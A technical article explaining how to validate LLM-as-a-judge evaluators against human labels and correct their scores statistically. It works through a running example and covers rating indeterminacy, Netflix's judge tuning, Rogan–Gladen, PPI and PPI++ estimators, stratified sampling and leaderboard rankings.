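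Evaluators can find more failures by oversampling the outputs that the judge fails. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) drew its validation sample evenly across the judge's labels, so that a rater who always gave the most common label would agree with the judge only half the time. Evaluators must then correct for the oversampling when calculating error rates. If the shop labels 84 answers that its judge passed and 80 that it failed, it should find about 8 bad answers in the first group and 60 in the second. The judge seems to have caught 60 of 68, a specificity of 0.88. But each answer in the first group represents 100 of the day's 10,000, while each in the second represents only 20. Weighted this way, the judge caught 1,200 bad answers and missed 800, so its specificity is 0.60.

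Evaluators should also calculate agreement separately for each criterion, because an average could hide a judge's weakness on the criterion that matters most for safety. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

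### When several labels are defensible

Agreement can be low even when raters are careful, because a rater may find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable, depending on how they read the rubric. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most evaluations still make the rater choose one label, so the data don't show when the rater found both reasonable.

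Suppose 30% of raters think an online comment is clearly toxic, 40% think it is clearly harmless, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If raters must pick one label and the last group splits evenly, 45% will choose "toxic". A second comment might also get 45% when every rater has a firm opinion. A moderator who wants to remove comments when at least half of raters find the label "toxic" reasonable should remove the first, because 60% do, and keep the second, because only 45% do. But the moderator can't tell the comments apart if the votes are the only information available.

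This causes trouble when people and judges settle doubtful cases differently. A judge that labels every doubtful case "harmless" will disagree with people who label them "toxic", even if both find the same cases doubtful. Guerdan and colleagues compared commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that relying on the usual agreement measures could lead to choosing the wrong judge. On toxicity, when each item had to get a single label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last. Once the comparison allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched people's about 30% less well.

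The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers had only people's forced choices for these tasks, not the full set of labels each person would accept. They therefore tried a range of assumptions about how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. When they assumed that people rarely accepted both, some of the usual measures did nearly as well as theirs. The reversal shows a possible failure but gives little evidence of how common it is.

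The easiest remedy is a rubric that explains how to judge doubtful cases. The shop could add a "maybe" label and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable, or it could tell them to fail any answer a customer might misread. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' full opinions only when the instructions cover such cases.

If that is impractical, raters can mark every label they find acceptable. For each output, the evaluator then compares the share of raters who accept a label with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it. This is more work for raters, but they only need to do it for some outputs. In the experiments, 100 outputs rated both ways were enough to adjust the remaining forced choices and do almost as well. An evaluator who has only old forced choices can still compare how the votes split instead of reducing them to a majority.

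### Tuning the judge and testing it

Tuning a judge usually means rewriting its rubric until its verdicts match the human labels. After enough rewrites, the rubric will fit the quirks of those examples, so the test needs labels that weren't used in the tuning. Arawjo recommends keeping the two sets completely separate, choosing the test outputs at random and labelling at least 30 for each condition. Thirty is a bare minimum, because a random 30 of the shop's answers would include about six bad ones, and a specificity estimated from six answers is typically off by 20 percentage points.

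Arawjo also suggests discarding or improving any judge whose squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2. The shop's judge reaches 0.36, but its raw scores still need correcting before any significance test.

Tuning a judge without human labels would be cheaper. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five judges. They had a model clarify the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Clarifying the wording seems to have made the judges' readings of the rubric more alike but no closer to the experts'.

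In October 2026, Google published guidance for auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises teams to check that a judge gives the same output the same score on repeated runs, measure its agreement with experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, and combine several judges. Combining judges includes using a separate evaluator for each criterion, which fits Liao and colleagues' findings, and comparing at least two models to spot deterioration without immediate human review. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because both can make the same mistake.

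Repeated runs have a similar limit, since a judge can be consistently biased. Norman and colleagues' proposed protocol therefore adds a test with the order of the two outputs swapped. It also requires at least two benchmarks, because a judge's rank on one poorly predicts its rank on another. Of their 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench's chat questions but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. For a shop or a hospital, labels from its own outputs are more useful than either benchmark.

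### How Netflix tuned its judges

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix went through the whole procedure for the short explanations that accompany its recommendations. One of these might describe a film as a funny holiday romance much like one the member has already watched. During experiments, Netflix's system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read.

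Netflix's writing experts set the criteria, which the company keeps confidential, and wrote guidelines that served as instructions for the raters and as the judges' first rubrics. The benchmark began with roughly 900 labelled explanations. Some came from the company's generator before it was fully built into the live service, experts wrote others to show known faults, and a model produced borderline cases for people to rate. Raters wrote a reason for every failure. About 54% of the explanations were failures, which gave the team enough bad examples to measure specificity. That share is far higher than in normal output, so the benchmark can't show how often the live system goes wrong.

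The team tuned a separate judge for each of three essential criteria. In each round, the judge labelled the examples and gave its reasons. When the judge and the raters both marked an explanation as failing, a second model, the meta-judge, checked whether their reasons matched. Another model then rewrote the rubric using the judge's wrong verdicts and the cases where it had correctly failed an explanation but for the wrong reason. The team kept the rubric that scored best on separate validation examples.

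The judge's reasons matter because Netflix also uses them to repair explanations. If an explanation gets a film's genre wrong but the judge's reason is about tone, the generator will change the tone and leave the mistake.

To choose between rubrics, the team gave specificity three times the weight of the other two measures:

score = 3 × specificity + sensitivity + reason agreement,

where reason agreement is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the raters. Suppose one rubric has a specificity of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a reason agreement of 0.70. It scores 4.05. A stricter rubric with 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 scores 4.25 and wins, although it would make more mistakes on a set with equal numbers of good and bad explanations. Netflix accepts this because it can rewrite or drop a good explanation that the judge rejects, but it can't take back a bad one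 that members have seen.

Human raters checked the meta-judge on 300 pairs of reasons and agreed with it 98.6% of the time. This is limited evidence of the meta-judge's accuracy, because readers don't know how many of the pairs really matched. If most did, a meta-judge that always answered "match" would also have scored well. Kong and colleagues warn that comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, and that the meta-judge and the main judge come from the same model family and may share errors.

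The stronger evidence for using reasons is a comparison with tuning on verdicts alone, which the team repeated on eight different splits of the data. On one criterion, using reasons improved specificity more but reduced sensitivity somewhat. On another, using reasons improved specificity, while tuning on verdicts alone made it fall sharply in every round, so the team would have had to keep the original rubric. On the remaining criterion, the methods did equally well because the original rubric was already so good.

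In production, the judges checked every explanation before members could see it. If one failed, the generator received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times. If it still failed, the system dropped the explanation. More than 75% eventually passed. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles than those who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Netflix considers gains of that size meaningful at its scale. The test shows that the explanations were useful, but not how much the judges contributed, because no group saw unchecked explanations.

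### Re-testing the judge in service

A judge that passes its first test can get worse later, because new kinds of output appear and, as Norman and colleagues note, providers sometimes change hosted models without telling users. During its test, Netflix sampled about 300 explanations every week, including some that the judges had passed at once, some that had needed revision and some that the system had dropped. The sample favoured new titles, where problems were most likely. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority verdict became the standard.

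The team then scored the judge and each individual rater against that standard. An alarm would go off if the judge fell more than two standard deviations below the raters' average on any measure. For example, if three raters have specificities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, their mean is 0.88 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the judge must reach at least 0.88 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.80. If the raters instead score 0.98, 0.86 and 0.74, the mean falls only to 0.86, but the standard deviation triples to 0.12 and the minimum drops to 0.62. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 would set off the alarm in the first case but not in the second.

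Kong and colleagues chose a moving floor so that the judge would not be penalised in weeks when the sample is hard for people too. But raters also disagree more when they are poorly trained or tired, and this lowers the floor just as a hard sample does. If the quality of the human work declines, the alarm might therefore not go off. With only three raters, the standard deviation also varies a lot by chance. An evaluator who adopts the rule should add a fixed minimum for the judge and investigate any sudden rise in disagreement among raters. The raters have a small advantage because each of them helps to decide the majority verdict and the judge does not, which makes the rule stricter.

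No alarm went off during the five weeks, either for new titles or for the sample as a whole. The judges may have stayed reliable, since five weeks is a short time, but the floor can drop so far that the lack of alarms is weak evidence of this. Because no alarm went off, the retuning that one would trigger has never run in the live service.

The people reading the weekly samples still kept finding faults that the agreement scores had missed. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they were worded. Others compared stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural settings. Some met every essential criterion and were still confusing. A judge and a rater who follow the same incomplete guidelines will both pass such an explanation, so no measure of agreement can reveal the gap. When a fault kept recurring, Netflix's experts revised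 the guidelines and retuned the judge to match. These findings are probably the best reason to keep reading samples after the scores have stabilized.

### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

Calibration treats the human label as correct, so every disagreement counts against the judge, sometimes unfairly. To test judges, Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one false claim in each set of source passages, for example by changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models answered questions from the altered passages, and the same three then judged every answer against the originals. In a separate step, one of the three, GPT-5.4, was given the planted claim and recorded whether each answer had repeated it. If a judge flagged an answer that had not repeated the claim, the flag counted as an apparent false alarm.

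A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error other than the planted claim. Two cases came from mistakes in the record of which answers repeated the claim, and one was unclear. In one of the 22, the question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the US financial regulator, had affected lease reporting. The answer avoided the planted claim, but the judge correctly flagged it for crediting the SEC with an accounting rule that the sources attribute to another body, the FASB.

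Only one person reviewed the 25 cases, which were chosen for variety. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The labels also came from a model that was looking for one type of error, while the judges were looking for any error. Human labels can have the same weakness if, for example, raters focus on prices while the judge checks the whole answer.

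MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to monitor millions of messages a month, and almost all their flags really were false alarms. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that only 0.6% pointed to a real problem. The company softened its rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge and flagged a message only when it failed every repeated run. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a set of invented severe failures. That test doesn't show whether they now miss milder problems.

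Much of MagicSchool's problem probably comes from how rare real failures are. In the shop's example, 1,200 of the judge's 1,600 flags (75%) are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers were bad, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 60 of them and wrongly flag 495 good ones, so only 11% of its flags would be correct.

Evaluators therefore can't assume that either the judge or the raters are right. A skilled reviewer should recheck a sample of outputs on which they disagreed, and some on which they agreed, without knowing which verdict came from the judge. If the shop rechecked only the 400 good answers that its judge had failed, every correction would improve the judge's record, and nobody would look for faults that both the judge and the panel had missed among the 7,600 answers they both passed. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer checked 31 answers that both the judge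 and the label had cleared and found no missed errors, but confirmed six of the nine apparent misses as real.

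## Correcting automated scores with a sample of human labels

The human labels used to measure a judge's error rates can also correct its average score. Suppose the furniture shop's panel labels 400 of the day's 10,000 answers, picked at random from those the shop did not use to tune the judge.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 300 | 16 | 316 |
| Unacceptable | 34 | 50 | 84 |
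| Total | 334 | 66 | 400 |

The panel accepts 79% of the sample and the judge passes 83.5% of it. Across all 10,000 answers, the judge passes 84%. The true share of acceptable answers is 80%, but the shop doesn't know that. It can estimate the share by working backwards from the judge's error rates, or by measuring the judge's average error on the sample and subtracting it from 84%.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

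Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that also works for LLM judges. The shop's judge has a pass rate of 0.40 + 0.55 × *p*, where *p* is the true share of acceptable answers. For any judge, the formula is

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × *p*.

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

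*p* = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J.

With the judge's true error rates, the estimate is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.80, which is the true share of acceptable answers. The correction also restores differences between systems. If the shop's previous model gave acceptable answers 70% of the time, the judge would pass 78.5% of its answers, only 5.5 points fewer than for the new model. The estimator corrects 78.5% to 70%.

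In practice, the shop has only estimates of the error rates. Its sample gives a sensitivity of 300/316 = 0.949 and a specificity of 50/84 = 0.595, so the corrected estimate is 79.9%. This is very close to the truth, but mostly by luck. The specificity comes from only 84 answers, and dividing by J nearly doubles any error in the numerator. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The panel's 400 labels alone give a standard error of 2.0 points, so the shop would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge than by correcting it this way.

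### The difference estimator

The shop can instead measure the judge's average error directly. On the labelled answers, the judge's figure is 4.5 points too high. Subtracting that from its figure for the whole day gives

84% − (83.5% − 79%) = 79.5%.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It works because the sample is random, so the judge's average error on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the outputs. The shop doesn't need to know why the judge errs, because the same subtraction corrects for a preference for long answers, headings or the judge's own model family.

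The same sum can also start from the human labels:

79% + (84% − 83.5%) = 79.5%.

The judge passed a slightly smaller share of the sampled answers than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average. The shop therefore raises the panel's figure by half a point.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied this idea to evaluating generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They used control variates, a technique for making an average less noisy using a related quantity whose own average is already known, in this case an automated metric such as ROUGE. The evaluator needs many more scores than labels. If the shop had scores for only the 400 labelled answers, the bracket above would be zero and the judge would add nothing.

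Prediction-powered inference (PPI) applies the same correction to averages and extends it to other statistics, such as regression coefficients. Its standard error depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. That error is +1 for a missed defect, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.1184 in this example. The variance of the human labels is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and that of the judge's verdicts is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344. The standard error is therefore

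√(0.1184 / 400 + 0.1344 / 10,000) = 0.018,

or 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the labels alone. (The formula treats the 400 answers and the 10,000 as separate samples. They overlap here, but the effect is negligible when people label only 4% of the answers.)

### Choosing the weight

PPI gives the judge's scores full weight, which is usually too much. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, let the weight vary. They call it λ:

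estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the labelled sample).

With λ = 0, the estimate is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is PPI. The bracket is zero on average, so any λ chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The evaluator can therefore pick the λ that gives the smallest variance. With *n* labels and *N* scores, the variance is

Var(human) / *n* + λ² × Var(judge) × (1/*n* + 1/*N*) − 2λ × Cov / *n*,

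where Cov is the covariance of the human and automated verdicts. The minimum is at

λ = Cov / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge)].

For pass/fail verdicts, the covariance is the variance of the human labels times J, here 0.16 × 0.55 = 0.088. The best weight is 0.088 / (1.04 × 0.1344) = 0.63. The estimate becomes 79% + 0.63 × 0.5% = 79.3%, and its standard error falls to 1.6 points.

Of the answers the judge passes, 90.5% are acceptable, compared with 25% of those it fails. A pass therefore raises the chance that an answer is acceptable by about 65 percentage points, whereas PPI treats it as raising the chance by 100. Dividing 0.65 by 1.04 gives 0.63, which accounts for the small random error in the judge's average over 10,000 answers.

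PPI gives the judge's scores full weight, which can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is weak. The variance is a parabola in the weight λ, so this happens whenever the best weight is below 0.5. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.95, the best weight would be 0.31, and the standard error would be 2.5 points for PPI, 2.0 for the labels alone and 1.9 for PPI++. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone.

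The shop has to estimate the weight λ from its labels. Chaganty and colleagues show that this adds a small bias, which soon becomes negligible as the number of labels grows. With few labels, the estimated weight can be far off, so Arawjo's software adjusts it towards a more stable value. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels.

### Why the squared correlation matters

Putting the best λ into the variance formula gives

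variance = (Var(human) / *n*) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the shop's case, ρ² = 0.088² / (0.16 × 0.1344) = 0.36. The judge's scores reduce the variance by 35% and the standard error by 19%. Scoring a million answers would only bring the reduction in variance to 36%, so beyond a certain point the shop needs a better judge or more labels.

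Because the correlation is squared, a mediocre judge helps very little. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the standard error by less than 5%, and halving the variance requires a correlation of at least 0.71. Arawjo suggests that the correction is worthwhile when ρ² is 0.4 or more, and the shop's judge is just below that threshold. But the shop already pays for the scores and labels, so the correction only adds a little arithmetic.

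Noise in the human labels also limits the gain. Chaganty and colleagues separate real differences in quality between outputs from disagreement among annotators. If the two contribute equally to the variance of the labels, even a metric that perfectly predicts the average human verdict can only halve the variance. Reducing disagreement with a clearer rubric may therefore help as much as improving the metric. This is one reason the measured savings covered in the next section are often modest.

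### Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ compared

When Rogan–Gladen uses the same random sample as PPI++, it is the same formula with λ = 1/J. All the estimates so far therefore differ only in how much they adjust for the half-point difference between the sample and the full set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the weight 1/J for the case in which evaluators reuse one system's labels for another.

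| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 79.0% | 2.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 79.3% | 1.6 |
| PPI | 1 | 79.5% | 1.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.84 | 79.9% | 2.7 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate moves almost three times as much as it should. That helped here because the sample was worse than average, but in other samples it would magnify noise. The uncorrected 84% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so its 95% interval, from 83.3% to 84.7%, looks very precise but excludes the true value.

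Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. In their simulations, the judges were right 60% to 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI did. For the weakest judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

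They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They kept about 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be informative. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals did not contain the true rate in any of the splits.

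These gaps are large partly because the judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The differences are much smaller with the shop's judge. Chen and colleagues also don't compare these methods with using the human labels alone. The textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human labels they kept would be about 25 points wide, so judges this weak probably added little. The results are good evidence for choosing PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen, but not for using a weak judge at all.

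Evaluators can sometimes reuse Rogan–Gladen's labels to correct another model's score, an advantage this comparison leaves out. Suppose the shop has no labels for its previous model, which the judge passes 78.5% of the time. The judge overstates the new model's quality by 4 points and the old model's by 8.5, because the old model produces more bad answers that the judge can wrongly pass. Subtracting the new model's 4-point error from the old model's pass rate would give 74.5%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 70% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

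If the judge's error rates differ between models, the correction can make a comparison worse. The judge's lower specificity on the rival model, which is from its own family, raised that model's pass rate to 86%. Applying the error rates from the shop's model gives (0.86 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 83.6%, but the true figure is 80%. The rival's false lead grows from 2 points to 3.6. Fiedler shows that dividing by J magnifies such mismatches for any estimator that shares labels in this way, and reports a case in which the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

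Evaluators should therefore label some outputs from every system before assuming that error rates carry over from one to another. If the shop can collect 400 labels for each of its two models, it might as well use PPI++ for both. The margin of error on the difference between the models would be just under five points, small enough to detect a ten-point gap.

### Sampling within score groups

The shop could get the same precision as PPI++ without any correction by using the judge's scores to choose the sample. The judge passes 84% of the answers, so the panel labels 336 that it passed and 64 that it failed, picked at random within each group. These groups are called strata. The shop then averages the labels in each stratum and weights the averages by the strata's true sizes. The standard error is

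√[(0.84 × 0.086 + 0.16 × 0.1875) / 400] = 0.016,

where 0.086 and 0.1875 are the variances of the human labels within the two strata. The shop gets the full benefit of the correction because it has fixed the judge's pass rate in the sample at 84%, so there is no unlucky difference left to adjust.

If the shop has drawn an ordinary random sample, it can weight the results afterwards. People accepted 300 of the 334 sampled answers that the judge passed and 16 of the 66 that it failed. Across all answers, the judge passed 84% and failed 16%, so the weighted acceptance rate is 0.84 × 300/334 + 0.16 × 16/66 = 79.3%. This matches PPI++ and is easier to explain to a manager.

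In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a correction adds to stratified sampling when the scores are more detailed than pass or fail. They used three sets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems, and sorted the outputs into ten strata by score. With the outputs stratified this way, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. They calculated that correction from the complete human labels, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, so the gain in practice would usually be smaller.

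Using more strata can increase the error. In one test with 100 labels, ten score bins in each of four task groups produced 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels. Five bins per group gave a lower error. With coarser strata, scores vary more within each stratum, so a correction can reduce the error more. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines stratification with correction and allows a different λ in each stratum.

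An evaluator can also take more labels from strata where human verdicts vary more. For the shop, the best split would be about 312 passed answers and 88 failed ones, but this would lower the standard error only from 1.60 to 1.58 points. The approach can increase error if the evaluator uses the judge's confidence to predict where human verdicts will vary. For one system in Liu and colleagues' tests, the judge rated the answers in its top stratum as almost certain to be supported by evidence, but people found support for only 77% of them. Allocating labels by confidence cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5 and raised the mean squared error by 72%. For another system, the same rule halved the error. Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with samples in proportion to each stratum's size.

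With scores on a scale, the relation to human labels may also be curved. For example, human reviewers may see little difference between answers the judge rates 4 and 5, but a large difference between those it rates 2 and 3. A single λ can't capture this. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the average human label for each score, assigning each output the average for its score, and using the labelled sample to correct the remaining error. In their simulations, PPI and PPI++ remained valid when the relation was curved, but this method gave narrower intervals.

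### When the error rates have bounds

Sometimes an evaluator has too few labels to measure the judge's error rates well but can still rule out extreme values. In the shop's sample, specificity is between about 0.53 and 0.65 and sensitivity is between about 0.93 and 0.96, each with 75% probability. The most pessimistic combination gives (0.84 + 0.53 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.53 − 1) = 75.5% acceptable answers, and the most optimistic gives 84.5%. Because this range includes the uncorrected 84%, the evaluator can't tell whether that figure is too high.

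*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with the labels and scores. It uses maximum likelihood, which finds the true share, sensitivity and specificity that would make the observed counts most likely. Without bounds, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The bounds rule out implausible error rates, which the method can easily produce when labels are few. With the shop's 400 labels, the estimates would fall within the bounds anyway.

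In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't use strata. A version with separate bounds for each stratum reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative tested. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

The bounds can be wrong. A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and the error doesn't average out. If the shop used an old test to fix specificity at 0.70 when the true value was 0.60, it would overstate the share of acceptable answers by about three points, even with far more labels and scores in the same proportion. Each point of error in sensitivity would bias the estimate four times as much, because there are four times as many acceptable answers as unacceptable ones. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by calculating the bounds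 from the labels themselves, so the bounds are loose when there are few labels. However, their mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, so the evidence for this version comes from experiments.

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate what share of outputs the judge would fail if the system were exactly at the limit, then lower that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the shop will use the model only if fewer than 25% of its answers are unacceptable. Based on the judge's error rates in the shop's sample, the judge would fail about 18.7% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. To keep the risk of approving a bad model to 5%, the shop must lower the threshold to 15.9%. The judge failed 16.0% of the model's answers, so the model narrowly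 misses approval.

If the shop knew the error rates exactly, the threshold would be 18.1% and the model would easily qualify. It would also qualify on the 400 human labels alone. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the judge's error rates the "oracle gap", and they acknowledge that PPI detects good models more often than their test does. Their test is easier to interpret, since it shows whether false alarms or missed defects are the problem. But the shop would be better off using PPI++ to decide whether the model qualifies and the error rates to diagnose problems.

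### What each method requires

All of these methods adjust automated scores towards the human labels, so the corrected score does not account for errors that the panel overlooks. They also need a sample that represents the outputs being evaluated, though what counts as representative depends on the method.

| Method | Labelled sample | Other conditions | Labels for a new system |
|---|---|---|---|
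| Rogan–Gladen | Good outputs typical of all good ones, and bad outputs typical of all bad ones | Stable error rates, and a J well above 0 | Reusable if the judge's error rates are the same |
| PPI and PPI++ | Random sample of the outputs | Many more scores than labels | New labels |
| Stratified sampling | Random sample within each stratum | Known stratum sizes | New labels |
| Bounded maximum likelihood | Random sample of the outputs | Bounds that contain the true error rates | New labels |

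Rogan–Gladen is less strict than PPI in one respect, because its sample can contain extra failures. If half of the sampled answers are bad, the sample can still give the right sensitivity and specificity, but the human average used by PPI would be far too low. Neither method works if the labels come only from answers that the judge failed, because that sample contains none of the defects that the judge missed.

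A random sample can also go out of date. If customers start asking about a new product range, last month's labels no longer represent this month's answers, and neither PPI nor PPI++ will detect the change.

### Rankings

Leaderboards often rank models by how often people prefer their answers. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. If model A's score is 0.4 above model B's, people should prefer A about 60% of the time:

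probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)).

Human votes alone can leave such rankings very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 mathematics leaderboard from Arena on which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

An LLM judge can predict the winner on many more prompts than people vote on, but the usual correction fails because the human votes are not a random sample of all possible comparisons. Platforms often choose to show more pairs that are closely matched or include a new model. This can distort the ranking when one score per model doesn't fully describe people's preferences, for example if they tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores then depend on which pairs people saw most, however many votes the platform collects.

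Sargent and colleagues therefore weight each vote by one over the probability that the platform would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 5% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. They use these weighted votes to correct the judge's predictions, with a separate λ for each pair because a judge may be good at comparing some models and poor at others. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as a ranking from the votes alone. The platform has to record the probabilities, though, and it must keep showing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect.

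Liu and colleagues found that methods with lower error on each system's score were not always better at picking the best system, because a ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems. Evaluators can test such differences with Arawjo's software, which applies the PPI correction to nine standard significance tests, including four based on ranks.

### Scores for groups of outputs

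Some metrics score a group of outputs together. A search engine's Precision@4, for example, is the share of its top four results that are relevant to the query. People label each result, but the metric has one value per query, so the correction has to compare the automated and human-labeled values for each query.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), the judge estimates the probability that each result is relevant. If the probabilities for one query are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is their average, 0.65. If people find two of the four results relevant, the human figure is 0.50 and the judge's error for that query is 0.15. The evaluator averages these errors over the labelled queries and uses the result to correct the judge's average for all queries, with a λ as before. Only the top four results affect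 the metric, so the judge doesn't need to score the millions of other documents in the collection.

Divekar's method assumes that the relevance of one result doesn't depend on the relevance of another. This doesn't affect Precision@4, because an average of probabilities is the same whether or not the results are related. The assumption would matter for a metric such as the share of queries for which all four results are relevant, since a judge that is wrong about one result may well be wrong about similar ones. Divekar has tested the method only on Precision@K, the general form for the top K results.

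The number of labels can also overstate the sample size when outputs come in groups. If the shop wants to know how many conversations contain no bad answers, it should sample whole conversations. If it labels every answer in 100 conversations of four answers each, it has 400 labels but a sample size of 100, and it should use 100 to calculate the standard error.

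## How much human labelling this saves, and when it misleads

In the furniture shop's example, the judge's scores cut the variance of the estimate by 35%, so the shop's 400 human labels are worth about as much as 610 would be without the judge. In published evaluations, the saving ranges from less than a tenth of the labels to about half, partly because some automated scorers are better than others and partly because researchers have measured savings in different ways. Evaluators can become confident in a wrong estimate if they reuse labels carelessly when making the correction, or if they skip the correction because the judge agreed well with people.

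### Savings in practice

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 crowd workers' judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, then worked out how many they could have done without. Correcting the human average with an automated metric reduced the cost by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance, so the small saving had to be due to the metrics and the labels. On one question-answering system, ROUGE scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgement. Of all the distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5, often because they were worded differently from the reference.

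The labels were also noisy. For four of the six human measures, disagreement among workers added about as much variance as the real differences between outputs. Each label would have been worth about three labels with a perfect metric, and about one and a half with noise-free workers. Asking workers to correct a summary and counting their edits reduced the noise to about a third, but raised the price from $0.15 to $0.40 per summary.

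Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, used newer metrics and expert annotators. They simulated an annotator who scores only 5% to 50% of a set of translated passages, and tried to predict the average score that person would have given the whole set. They reported cutting the average error by up to 20%, although the cut was nearer 23% in their Chinese–English development data. Because variance is the square of the error, a 20% smaller error is worth about 56% more labels. Only part of this gain came from automated metrics, since sampling evenly across documents, without any metric, helped about as much as the metrics did alone. The gain is also an average over many samples. In any single sample, the estimate from stratified sampling was only slightly more likely than the plain average to be closer to the full-set score.

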